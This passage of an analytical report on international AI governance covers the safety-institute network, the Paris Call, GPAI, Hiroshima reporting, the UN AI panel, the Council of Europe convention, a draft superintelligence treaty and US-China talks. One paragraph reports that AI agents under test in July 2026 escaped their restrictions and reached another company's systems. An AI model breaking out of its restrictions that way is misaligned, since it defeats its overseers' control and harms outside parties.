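On a more favourable reading, the new name kept the United States in the network. The Trump administration disliked the language of AI safety, and the network stopped using it while continuing to develop tests. A month after the renaming, Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 bodies, but the network was not among them. The British institute still listed the United States as a member in mid-2026. The new guidance also builds on a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the American institute.

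This does not prove that the name kept the United States in the network. The network is small and cheap, and Trump's officials might have left it alone whatever its name. The administration also had reason to stay, since American companies benefit if other countries adopt tests based on American standards. The British government has never said that it changed the name to satisfy Washington.

Membership also requires little of a country, as the joint exercise on agents shows. The network changed its name after that exercise, so American participation in the next one would be stronger evidence for the favourable reading of the change. If the United States remains a member but contributes neither test results nor experts, the network will have gained very little by giving up its original name.

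The favourable reading gained some support in November 2026, when several governments and companies wanted to work together on severe risks again and chose to build on the network's methods.

### The Paris call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about fifty people, in Paris and by video, to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models. They included the prime ministers of Britain, Canada and Japan, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, according to AWP's *KI-Risiken*. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Macron had hosted the summit that dropped the work on severe risk, and he was now leading an effort to resume it. This suggests that a change in how leaders see a problem can matter as much as a change of leader.

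Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) names the first signatories of the call. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society organizations and research institutes also signed. Global News counts Japan among the first governments to endorse the call, but other reports list only these six governments.

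ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for evaluating and managing risks, using the institute network's work. The evaluations will focus especially on cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and the loss of control over AI systems. Signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promised to improve early warnings about serious incidents and to consider setting up a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

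Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, build in ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments plan to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers and have promised to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

The French presidency presented the declaration as the first to unite company commitments behind a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color. Companies had already made voluntary promises in Seoul, so the claim holds only in a narrow sense. The new elements are mainly details, in particular the public repository and the link between the companies' promises and the network's methods.

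BetaKit reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had both signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Independent experts can test some of the absent companies' models without permission, because several developers, including many in China, let anyone download their models. But the experts can do this only after release, when a warning is much less useful.

Several of the companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, are American. An American developer can evidently agree to outside evaluation even when its government stays out, so the absence of the United States does less damage than it would in a body that only governments can join. But a company can drop a voluntary promise, for instance if it fears that a rival outside the agreement will release a model first.

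Critics have focused on enforcement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the content of the call, but he thinks it will fail without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards have failed before.

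The safety frameworks that companies published after Seoul are a partial answer to this criticism, since they show that developers sometimes keep voluntary promises. The public repository could also help, because anyone could see which developers had submitted nothing. It would reveal less about whether a model is dangerous, because signatories need to publish only non-sensitive results. They are likely to keep the most alarming findings about weapons or cyberattacks confidential.

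Support for the call grew quickly. Within two weeks, 17 states had endorsed it, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The article also reports that 32 states and the European Commission had signed a separate call by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier models. By the end of a UN summit in Barbados later that month, Macron was claiming the support of 18 leaders and 11 companies.

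Macron also argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before they can sell in a market, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. This requirement would give the call the enforcement it lacks and could reach Google and Meta, which both want European customers. But each government, or the European Union, would have to turn the principles into law, and not all of them want the same rules. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

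Macron has little time to persuade them. His second term ends in May 2027, a few weeks before the Geneva summit, and the French constitution bars him from a third consecutive term. Britain could take over some of the work, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI high on the agenda when the country chairs the G20 in 2027.

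## AI bodies housed in the OECD and the United Nations

The AI summits have no permanent staff to follow up on governments' promises. Some other AI initiatives have no treaty of their own but get their staff from an existing organization. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a treaty body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) and collects reports from companies under the G7's Hiroshima Process. United Nations staff support a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments.

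### How the Global Partnership on AI began

Canada first proposed the partnership as an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. France took up the idea, and every G7 member except the United States supported it at the 2019 Biarritz summit. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the first Trump administration joined in 2020 partly to shape the group and partly to build a coalition to isolate China. The founders changed the name because the administration wanted no association with the climate panel. The administration also wanted the OECD to host the partnership.

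The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) started in June 2020 with 14 countries and the European Union. The United States joined under Trump's first administration, so GPAI was not a project of his opponents when he returned to office in 2025. The OECD still lists the United States as a member. Trump has ordered the country to leave 66 bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

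The OECD provided the secretariat, but two national research centres, Inria in Paris and CEIMIA in Montreal, organized the expert working groups that did most of the substantive work. A third centre, in Tokyo, joined later.

### Why the partnership struggled

Brookings gives three reasons for GPAI's difficulties. First, other members felt that Canada and France controlled the work. Second, GPAI was short of money, because governments can rarely pay another government's research centre and the founders had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small or voluntary. As a result, staff often left. Third, members disagreed about GPAI's purpose. Many experts expected to recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries wanted practical tools for carrying out policies that governments made elsewhere. Brookings estimates that a new international body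 needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

GPAI had OECD staff throughout this period, so having a host did not prevent these problems. The hosting was also temporary. The secretariat depended on an agreement between Canada, France and the OECD that ran out in December 2023 (GPAI, 2024). The members failed to negotiate a new one and extended the old one by six months. A working group then gave them the choice of moving the secretariat out of the OECD or combining GPAI with the OECD's own work on AI. They chose to combine the two, and ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 July 2024.

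Changes of government do not explain this crisis. Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau, the two leaders who had promoted GPAI, were both still in office and discussed its future privately at the G7 summit that June. Joe Biden had replaced Donald Trump in 2021, but the problems that Brookings describes date from GPAI's original design.

### What survived the merger

| | Before the merger | Since the merger |
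|---|---|---|
| Members | 29 | 44 countries at first; 46 and the European Union in 2026 |
| Secretariat | OECD staff, under an agreement with an end date | OECD staff, with no separate agreement to renew |
| Annual contribution | €54,000 | €20,000, only for members that do not already fund the OECD |
| National research centres | Ran the working groups | Propose projects and sit on a steering group |
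| Experts | A separate group | Combined with the OECD's network |
| Website | Its own | Part of the OECD's |

GPAI kept its name, members and three centres but lost most of its independence. Science|Business (2024) described the result as "just another programme at the OECD", although one in which non-OECD countries can help make decisions. Anyone counting organizations would probably record a merger, which understates how much of the cooperation continued.

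The experts lost some freedom. A report can carry the GPAI name only if the members approve it by consensus. Experts may run other projects under a related brand, but members first get three weeks to comment, and GPAI does not fund them. In exchange, the experts' work can now directly inform the OECD's policy recommendations, which is closer to what many of them wanted in 2020.

GPAI was still active in February 2026, when its ministers met in New Delhi alongside the AI summit and welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members, according to GPAI's summary (2026). The projects they highlighted include data on computing power, analysis of AI agents, a policy toolkit and a study of AI in agriculture, but none involves testing frontier models for severe risks.

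### The Hiroshima Process and its reports

Japan used its G7 presidency in 2023 to start the Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. The code could easily have lapsed, since the G7 has no secretariat and its presidency rotates every year. Italy, which held the presidency next, made the code a priority. The members asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how developers applied it (G7, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, 2024).

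The OECD tried out a questionnaire in mid-2024 and launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, 18 days after Trump's second inauguration. Companies answer questions on subjects such as how they assess risks and report incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. By the launch, thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, had committed to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). The first round, in April, had reports from 19 organizations.

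By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, from about 44 organizations. Sixteen of the 25 organizations that reported in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, reported again in 2026. Amazon and Mistral AI had pledged to use the latest version of the questionnaire but had not yet done so, and no Chinese developer has reported.

The rising total is a poor measure of participation by frontier AI developers, because many of the new participants do not build frontier models. They include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. This broader participation was partly deliberate, as the OECD (2026) designed the new version, launched in May 2026, to be easier for small and medium-sized companies. It now has different questions for model developers and for companies that only use AI.

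The OECD does not check whether the reports are true, and it tells companies to leave out confidential information. Readers can learn from a report that a company says it tests for dangerous capabilities, but not whether the tests were any good. If a company stopped reporting, the public could see that it had stopped, but the company would face no penalty.

Since the G7 agreed on the code, the governing party has changed in the United States, Britain and Germany, and the G7 presidency has passed from Japan to Italy, then Canada, then France. Reports continued to arrive during Canada's year, and the OECD launched the new version alongside a ministerial meeting during France's. The United States is due to take over in 2027, which will be a harder test because the Trump administration is hostile to foreign AI rules, though it may not object to a voluntary report.

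The governments' work on thresholds for severe risk did not continue after its host changed. The Hiroshima reporting probably lasted partly because the OECD's staff had instructions to continue it whoever held the G7 presidency, whereas nobody had a similar job for the thresholds. The reporting is also easier because it requires almost nothing from governments, while setting thresholds requires them to agree on which risks are unacceptable.

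### The United Nations panel and Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. No country had to ratify the resolution, and both bodies were at work within a year.

The United States did not block the resolution, but the Trump administration opposes giving the UN a leading role in AI. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

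The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Its preliminary report, released about a week before the first Dialogue, warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

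The panel has also started to publish shorter briefs and comment on recent events. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. The panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The panel could assess the incident because the companies had disclosed it. It gives scientific advice and does not inspect developers, so it would know much less about an incident that a developer kept secret.

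The first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, drew more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. Okonji (2026), in *UN, ITU Plan Global Dialogue to Address AI-influenced Social, Economic Realities*, reports that the Dialogue's staff come from three UN bodies: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office. UNESCO and the UN are both short of money, but sharing the work among three offices gives it some protection, since one could do more if another had to do less.

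The many countries involved found it hard to agree on much. In written submissions before the meeting, governments' top priority was helping countries with less AI expertise, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the statements made in Geneva. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, but the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Many governments called for some coordination of rules but said little about where to deal with risks to peace and security. According to the article, access to AI technology is the theme most likely to produce commitments.

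The two ambassadors who chaired the Dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. They reported areas of agreement, such as protecting children, but acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026 to build support for the next Dialogue, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the Dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that their task is more demanding than their predecessors' because they must also hold negotiations to find "common understandings" on priorities. These will feed into a UN review of digital cooperation in September 2027.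 Singapore's proposal for a UN convention on AI safeguards may also come up, although the Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### What a host can protect

The OECD and the United Nations provide the AI bodies they house with staff who do not answer to any one country's ministers. After an election, the same officials still know which companies have reported and when the next meeting is due. In a coalition without a secretariat, the government hosting the next meeting has to keep track of this, and it may have other priorities.

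A host can also protect an initiative's budget, but only if the money comes from the host's core funds. GPAI gained this protection only with the merger. The three research centres still lack it because their own governments fund them, and a new Canadian government could close the one in Montreal without asking the OECD. Extra voluntary contributions are equally unprotected, and UNESCO's experience suggests that donors would attach conditions to them.

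International bodies are harder to neglect when their work follows a regular schedule. GPAI's main working body meets twice a year, companies can update their Hiroshima reports annually, and the UN has set the date and place of its next Dialogue. A new government that wanted to end these meetings would have to persuade others to cancel them, whereas an informal coalition can lapse because nobody offers to host. But ministers can still stay away or not take the results seriously.

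The host's members remain the largest risk. GPAI decides by consensus, so a member's new government that disliked a project on frontier AI could stop it without leaving or cutting its contribution. UNASUR's members used the same rule to keep its top post empty. If the United States left the OECD, GPAI would also suffer, even if the decision had nothing to do with GPAI.

The General Assembly can act by majority, so the United States could not prevent the appointment of the UN panel. This makes the panel less vulnerable to an American election than GPAI. But the US government, which has the most influence over frontier developers, has no stake in the panel's success and could discourage American companies from helping it.

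Being hosted by the OECD or the UN may also change what an initiative does. GPAI works on agriculture, the Hiroshima Process recruits small companies, and governments at the UN want to talk about access to technology. These are reasonable priorities for the two organizations, whose members mostly have no frontier developers, and many countries can agree on them. An initiative could therefore outlast several governments while doing less and less work on the most capable models.

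Governments could reduce this risk by giving the host a narrow task and the core funding for it. If nine governments agreed to exchange safety test results, for example, OECD staff could store them securely, remind members when new ones were due and publish the names of those that had stopped sending them. The staff could not make a government resume, but the other members would learn about the lapse within months and could look for another source of warnings.

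## AI treaties, signed and proposed

The AI bodies at the OECD and the United Nations began work without treaties of their own, so they did not have to wait for national legislatures. Governments have also negotiated an AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States signed that day, two months before the election that returned Donald Trump to office. More than two years later, the convention has not entered into force, and only the European Union has ratified it.

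### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, has 46 member countries and is best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Its members negotiated the AI convention for two years with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. They adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

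Under the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), each party promises to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and to prevent people from using it to undermine courts or democratic institutions. Each party must also require suitable transparency, for example about AI-generated content, and make sure someone is accountable for harm. An independent body in each country would oversee compliance. Governments would report within two years to a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the countries that have ratified. The convention provides no penalties, and parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

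Much of the work on frontier AI falls outside these duties. A party does not have to apply them to activities that protect its national security, and the convention does not cover national defence. It also leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. A developer could therefore build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and most of the convention would probably not apply until the model was released. Parties would still have to exchange useful information about risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate".

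The convention applies in full to companies when they work for a public authority. For all other companies, each government chooses between applying the convention's main principles and taking "other appropriate measures", which the text does not define. Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. "Exemption" is a little strong for the private sector, since every party must do something about the risks from companies, but a government could meet that duty by doing very little.

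A government can change its declaration at any time, so after an election a new government could move its companies from the full principles to weaker measures without leaving the convention or asking the other parties.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The Council of Europe's AI convention enters into force three to four months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It had 21 signatories by 23 October 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Fifteen are members of the Council of Europe. The others are the European Union, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. A Council of Europe leaflet describes all G7 members as signatories, although France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature.

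The EU took twenty months to ratify the convention. The Commission sent its proposal to the member governments in June 2025 (European Commission, *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. Its task was easier than that of most signatories because it could apply the convention to companies through its existing AI law.

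Four more signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, must ratify the convention before it can take effect. Even if all four did so in December 2026, it would not take effect until April 2027.

Elections explain little of this delay. Norway signed on the first day, promised to apply the full principles to companies and has had the same prime minister ever since, but it has not ratified. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article whose title means "easy to sign, harder to keep", reports an explanation by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. He calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments got credit for supporting it when they signed. Ratification would require work in parliament and possibly new laws, and it would help start a conference that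 could examine how governments apply the convention.

### What became of the American signature

The Treaty Database still lists the US signature but no ratification. President Biden signed with four and a half months left in office and did not complete ratification. Trump did not need to withdraw, because a president who does not want a treaty can leave it unratified. To leave the Iran deal and UNESCO, he had to announce a decision and defend it.

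A government that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to ratify. Bill Clinton's administration signed the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and George W. Bush's administration ended the duty this way in 2002.

Ratification before the election would have given the other parties only a little more protection. A party can withdraw from the convention by giving notice, and the withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed. If a president gave notice on taking office on 20 January, the withdrawal would take effect on 1 May.

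### The cost of the delay

The network of AI safety institutes is a useful comparison because it began at almost the same time as the Council of Europe's convention. Four days after the Council adopted the convention, governments meeting in Seoul announced their intention to create the network.

| | Council of Europe convention | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|
| First agreed text | 17 May 2024, after two years of negotiation | 21 May 2024 |
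| Signature or launch | 5 September 2024 | 21 November 2024 |
| First joint work | None under the convention | A joint test, finished by the launch |
| Position in late 2026 | Not in force | Three joint tests and one guidance document |
| United States | Signed but has not ratified | Still a member, but not listed in the test of AI agents |

The network started work within six months, while the convention has been awaiting ratifications for more than two years. This comparison favours the network because its members promised very little and could begin without changing any laws. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, while the convention has kept its original wording.

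Until the convention enters into force, its conference cannot meet, governments do not have to report, countries that did not help negotiate it cannot join, and the parties cannot amend it. Its definitions and exemptions date from early 2024, and developers have released several generations of models since.

A treaty on frontier AI could face a longer delay. The Council of Europe's convention takes effect once any five signatories ratify it, as long as at least three are Council members, so no single government can block it. A frontier AI treaty would achieve much less without the United States and China, so its drafters might require both to ratify it before it took effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 similarly cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, including the United States. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it is still not in force.

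Suppose a treaty needed four named countries to ratify it, each took two years to do so, and each country's government had a one-in-four chance of losing power in any year. The chance that all four governments would still be in office after two years is 0.75⁸, or about 10%. Some of the new governments would ratify anyway, but the treaty would probably need the support of at least one government that had not negotiated it.

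The test-ban treaty also offers a partial remedy. Its signatories set up a preparatory commission, which built a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear explosions and operates it even though the treaty has not taken effect. An AI treaty could likewise let its staff start hiring experts and developing tests as soon as it was signed. Until the treaty took effect, though, governments and companies would give the staff access only voluntarily.

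### What governments asked for in autumn 2026

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. It calls for mandatory tests before companies release frontier models, with enough access for outside experts to assess the risks, and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore among the signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. By late November, 32 states had signed.

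The statement is a non-binding request that UN members "consider" a new international body to set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI systems reach agreed levels of capability. Governments could create a forum for such meetings by resolution, but a body with a legal right to inspect companies would need a treaty or matching national laws. The statement does not specify which.

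Four days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should explore "all options", including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general principles and creates institutions, leaving detailed rules to later agreements, usually called protocols. Balakrishnan said AI might also need an institution with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The ITU mainly sets technical standards, while the IAEA also carries out inspections, so the two models would give a new AI body very different powers. He thought it was too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

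UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments at a summit in Barbados on 23 November to agree by next year on a multilateral framework with independent oversight, but did not say whether it should be a treaty, according to The Brussels Times. The European Parliament also backed an international agreement that month, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to the newspaper's *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

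| Proposal | Legal form |
|---|---|
| Statement by 21 countries and the European Commission | Non-binding statement; a new body to "consider", with no legal form specified |
| Singapore | A UN framework convention, as one option to explore |
| European Parliament | An international agreement, probably a treaty, since its model is one |
| UN Secretary-General | A "framework" by 2027, which could be a treaty, a resolution or a declaration |

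A declaration or a General Assembly resolution could meet Guterres's deadline, but a treaty almost certainly could not take effect by then. If governments began negotiating in January 2027 and matched the Council of Europe's pace, they would finish the text in early 2029, open it for signature that summer and still be waiting for ratifications in the second half of 2031. Trump's successor, who will take office in January 2029, would decide whether the United States signed.

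### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have written the text of a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that believes such AI would probably cause human extinction if built with present methods. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

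The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Governments would track specialized AI training chips and ban groups of more than 16 leading chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. They would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.

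The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. Tying its duration to a condition rather than a date addresses the risk that a new government would let it expire. With a five-year term, opponents would only need to block a renewal. But thirty years would include seven or eight US presidential elections, and any new president could claim that the condition had been met. The agreement would be much safer if an independent body had to confirm that claim.

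The rules for changing the agreement are also meant to keep a new government from blocking necessary updates. The computing limits would need regular revision because developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing. If their efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a training run at the limit would produce a model that would have taken eight times as much computing at the start. Under the Council of Europe's convention, an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so one government could keep an outdated rule in place. Scher and colleagues would let an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, adjust the limits without consulting dozens of governments.

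*Article III*, a related draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets the head of the treaty's staff tighten the limits immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. This would keep the rules current during an election or a change of government, when ministers might be slow to act. But if either power's government disagreed with the change, it could probably withhold its approval and let the change lapse. The two powers could also agree to raise the limits, and smaller members could do little about it.

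*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests leaving the exact numbers out of a final treaty, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the details of inspections. Governments could then change a number without ratifying the treaty again. A new government could also weaken the rules without a vote in its legislature.

The draft's measures against countries outside the agreement include sanctions, limits on chip exports and, if necessary, action to disrupt the development of superintelligence. A country that withdrew would presumably face the same measures, which would seriously deter most governments from leaving. However, the United States and China would have to use them against each other.

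The notice period for withdrawal would matter more than in most treaties. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Three months' notice, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would give the other countries only half that time to respond before the departing country could lawfully resume training. A longer period would help only if inspectors could stay at the monitored facilities until it ended. Keeping most advanced chips in known places would also help, since other governments could quickly see whether the departing country had started a large training run.

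Funding is another weak point, as UNASUR and UNESCO found when members stopped paying. The draft reduces this risk by relying partly on national agencies to find chips and check the other side's compliance. If one government stopped funding the shared staff, the other could continue its own checks. Smaller countries would lose more, because few have intelligence services that could replace the shared inspectors. The Council of Europe's convention is cheaper to run because the Council's existing secretariat would support the conference. Parties outside the Council would also contribute, but each would agree on its amount with the Council's ministers, so a new government could press for a smaller share.

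### Restraint as self-interest

A treaty would depend less on these clauses if each government had its own reasons to comply. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, a new president who cared only about American interests would still have a reason to continue that restraint.

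But this reason weakens if either side expects the agreement to end soon. Suppose each year of mutual restraint is worth two points more to each country than a year in which both race, and breaking the agreement first brings a one-time gain of 20 points. Each country then does better by keeping an agreement it expects to last more than ten years. If every US presidential election had an even chance of ending the agreement, it would last eight years on average and be worth only 16 points. China would do better by breaking it at once, and so would the United States if it expected China to do so. The prospect of elections could therefore undermine the agreement even if no new president opposed it.

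The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a treaty would have to make restraint last longer, for example by winning support in both US parties, or reduce the gain from cheating. Martin and Kelly (2026) address the second option in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*. They argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify through reports and independent audits. If auditors discover a violation after a month, the cheating country gains a much smaller lead than if the violation stays hidden for a year.

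Audits would also reveal if a new government stayed in the treaty but quietly stopped enforcing it. But the auditors, like the inspectors in Iran, could only report the problem. The other side would have to respond, most obviously by resuming its own development, which would end the restraint.

### Whether to wait for a framework convention

Many supporters of an AI treaty want to start with general principles. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes that governments quickly adopt a convention on sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks and making major decisions legitimately. Protocols, including one on public safety and security, would then deal with the most urgent problems. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) also calls for urgent international legal efforts in response to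 warnings from the heads of AI companies.

This approach helps when governments change. A new government that dislikes one protocol can refuse to join it but stay in the convention, so it still attends the meetings and a later government can join the protocol. Argentina, Brazil and Colombia returned to UNASUR in a similar way, using its treaty. The convention's staff could keep preparing new protocols while a hostile government was in office.

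Environmental treaties have a mixed record. Governments adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in March 1985 and agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that damage it, in September 1987. The protocol was in force by January 1989. On climate change, they adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol did not take effect until 2005. Bill Clinton's administration signed it in 1998, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The ozone negotiators had an easier problem, since only a few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were becoming available. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no comparable substitute to sell.

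The Council of Europe's convention is itself a framework that governments can supplement with further agreements, such as a protocol on frontier models, instead of starting again at the UN. But China took no part in negotiating the convention, and it could join only after the convention took effect and every party consented. A UN convention would be open to more countries, though its negotiators would have to reconcile more interests.

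One argument against waiting for a treaty is that governments may lack the information it would need. Lee and Hedlin (2026), in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect binding and verifiable agreements between the United States and China to take a long time. They note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has broad authority over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no specialized central body for AI safety.

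A treaty that required the two governments to exchange incident reports would achieve little at first, because neither can count on receiving the reports from its own companies. Each could fix this without a treaty. They could also try out the exchange informally and learn which incidents are worth reporting before they write a legal definition.

Supporters of a treaty can reply that early informal success might reduce the pressure to negotiate anything stronger. This worry is reasonable, since most informal groups never gain a treaty. But governments can work on both at once, and laws that require companies to report to regulators would be useful under either arrangement. Such laws would also be harder for a new government to drop than the voluntary accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026, which does not require this reporting. A new president could abandon the accord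 without a vote, while repealing a reporting law would require Congress.

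## The United States and China: a bilateral channel and two rival groups

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an informal channel for exchanging reports of AI incidents. A treaty requiring them to do so is a distant prospect. Each country also leads a group of countries with its own plans for AI. The United States leads Pax Silica, an informal coalition, and China leads the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement appears to be a treaty.

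### The Geneva talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks six months earlier. The American delegation, from the White House and the State Department, wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by the foreign ministry, objected to American restrictions on its access to technology. The two sides issued no joint statement.

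Officials discussed a second round but had not held one when Biden left office eight months later. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks between officials had stalled by then, so the change of government did not end them. But it may have prolonged the pause, because another 20 months passed before the Trump administration held AI talks with China.

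The new talks seem to have started afresh. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's United Daily News, calls the September 2026 round the first AI dialogue between the two countries, despite the earlier talks in Geneva. "First" may only mean the first under Trump, but neither government presented the talks as a continuation of Geneva. The new round also had different leaders, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also handle trade between the two countries.

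### What the two governments agreed in September

Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal did not cover export controls on chips, so it did not settle the dispute that had divided the delegations in Geneva.

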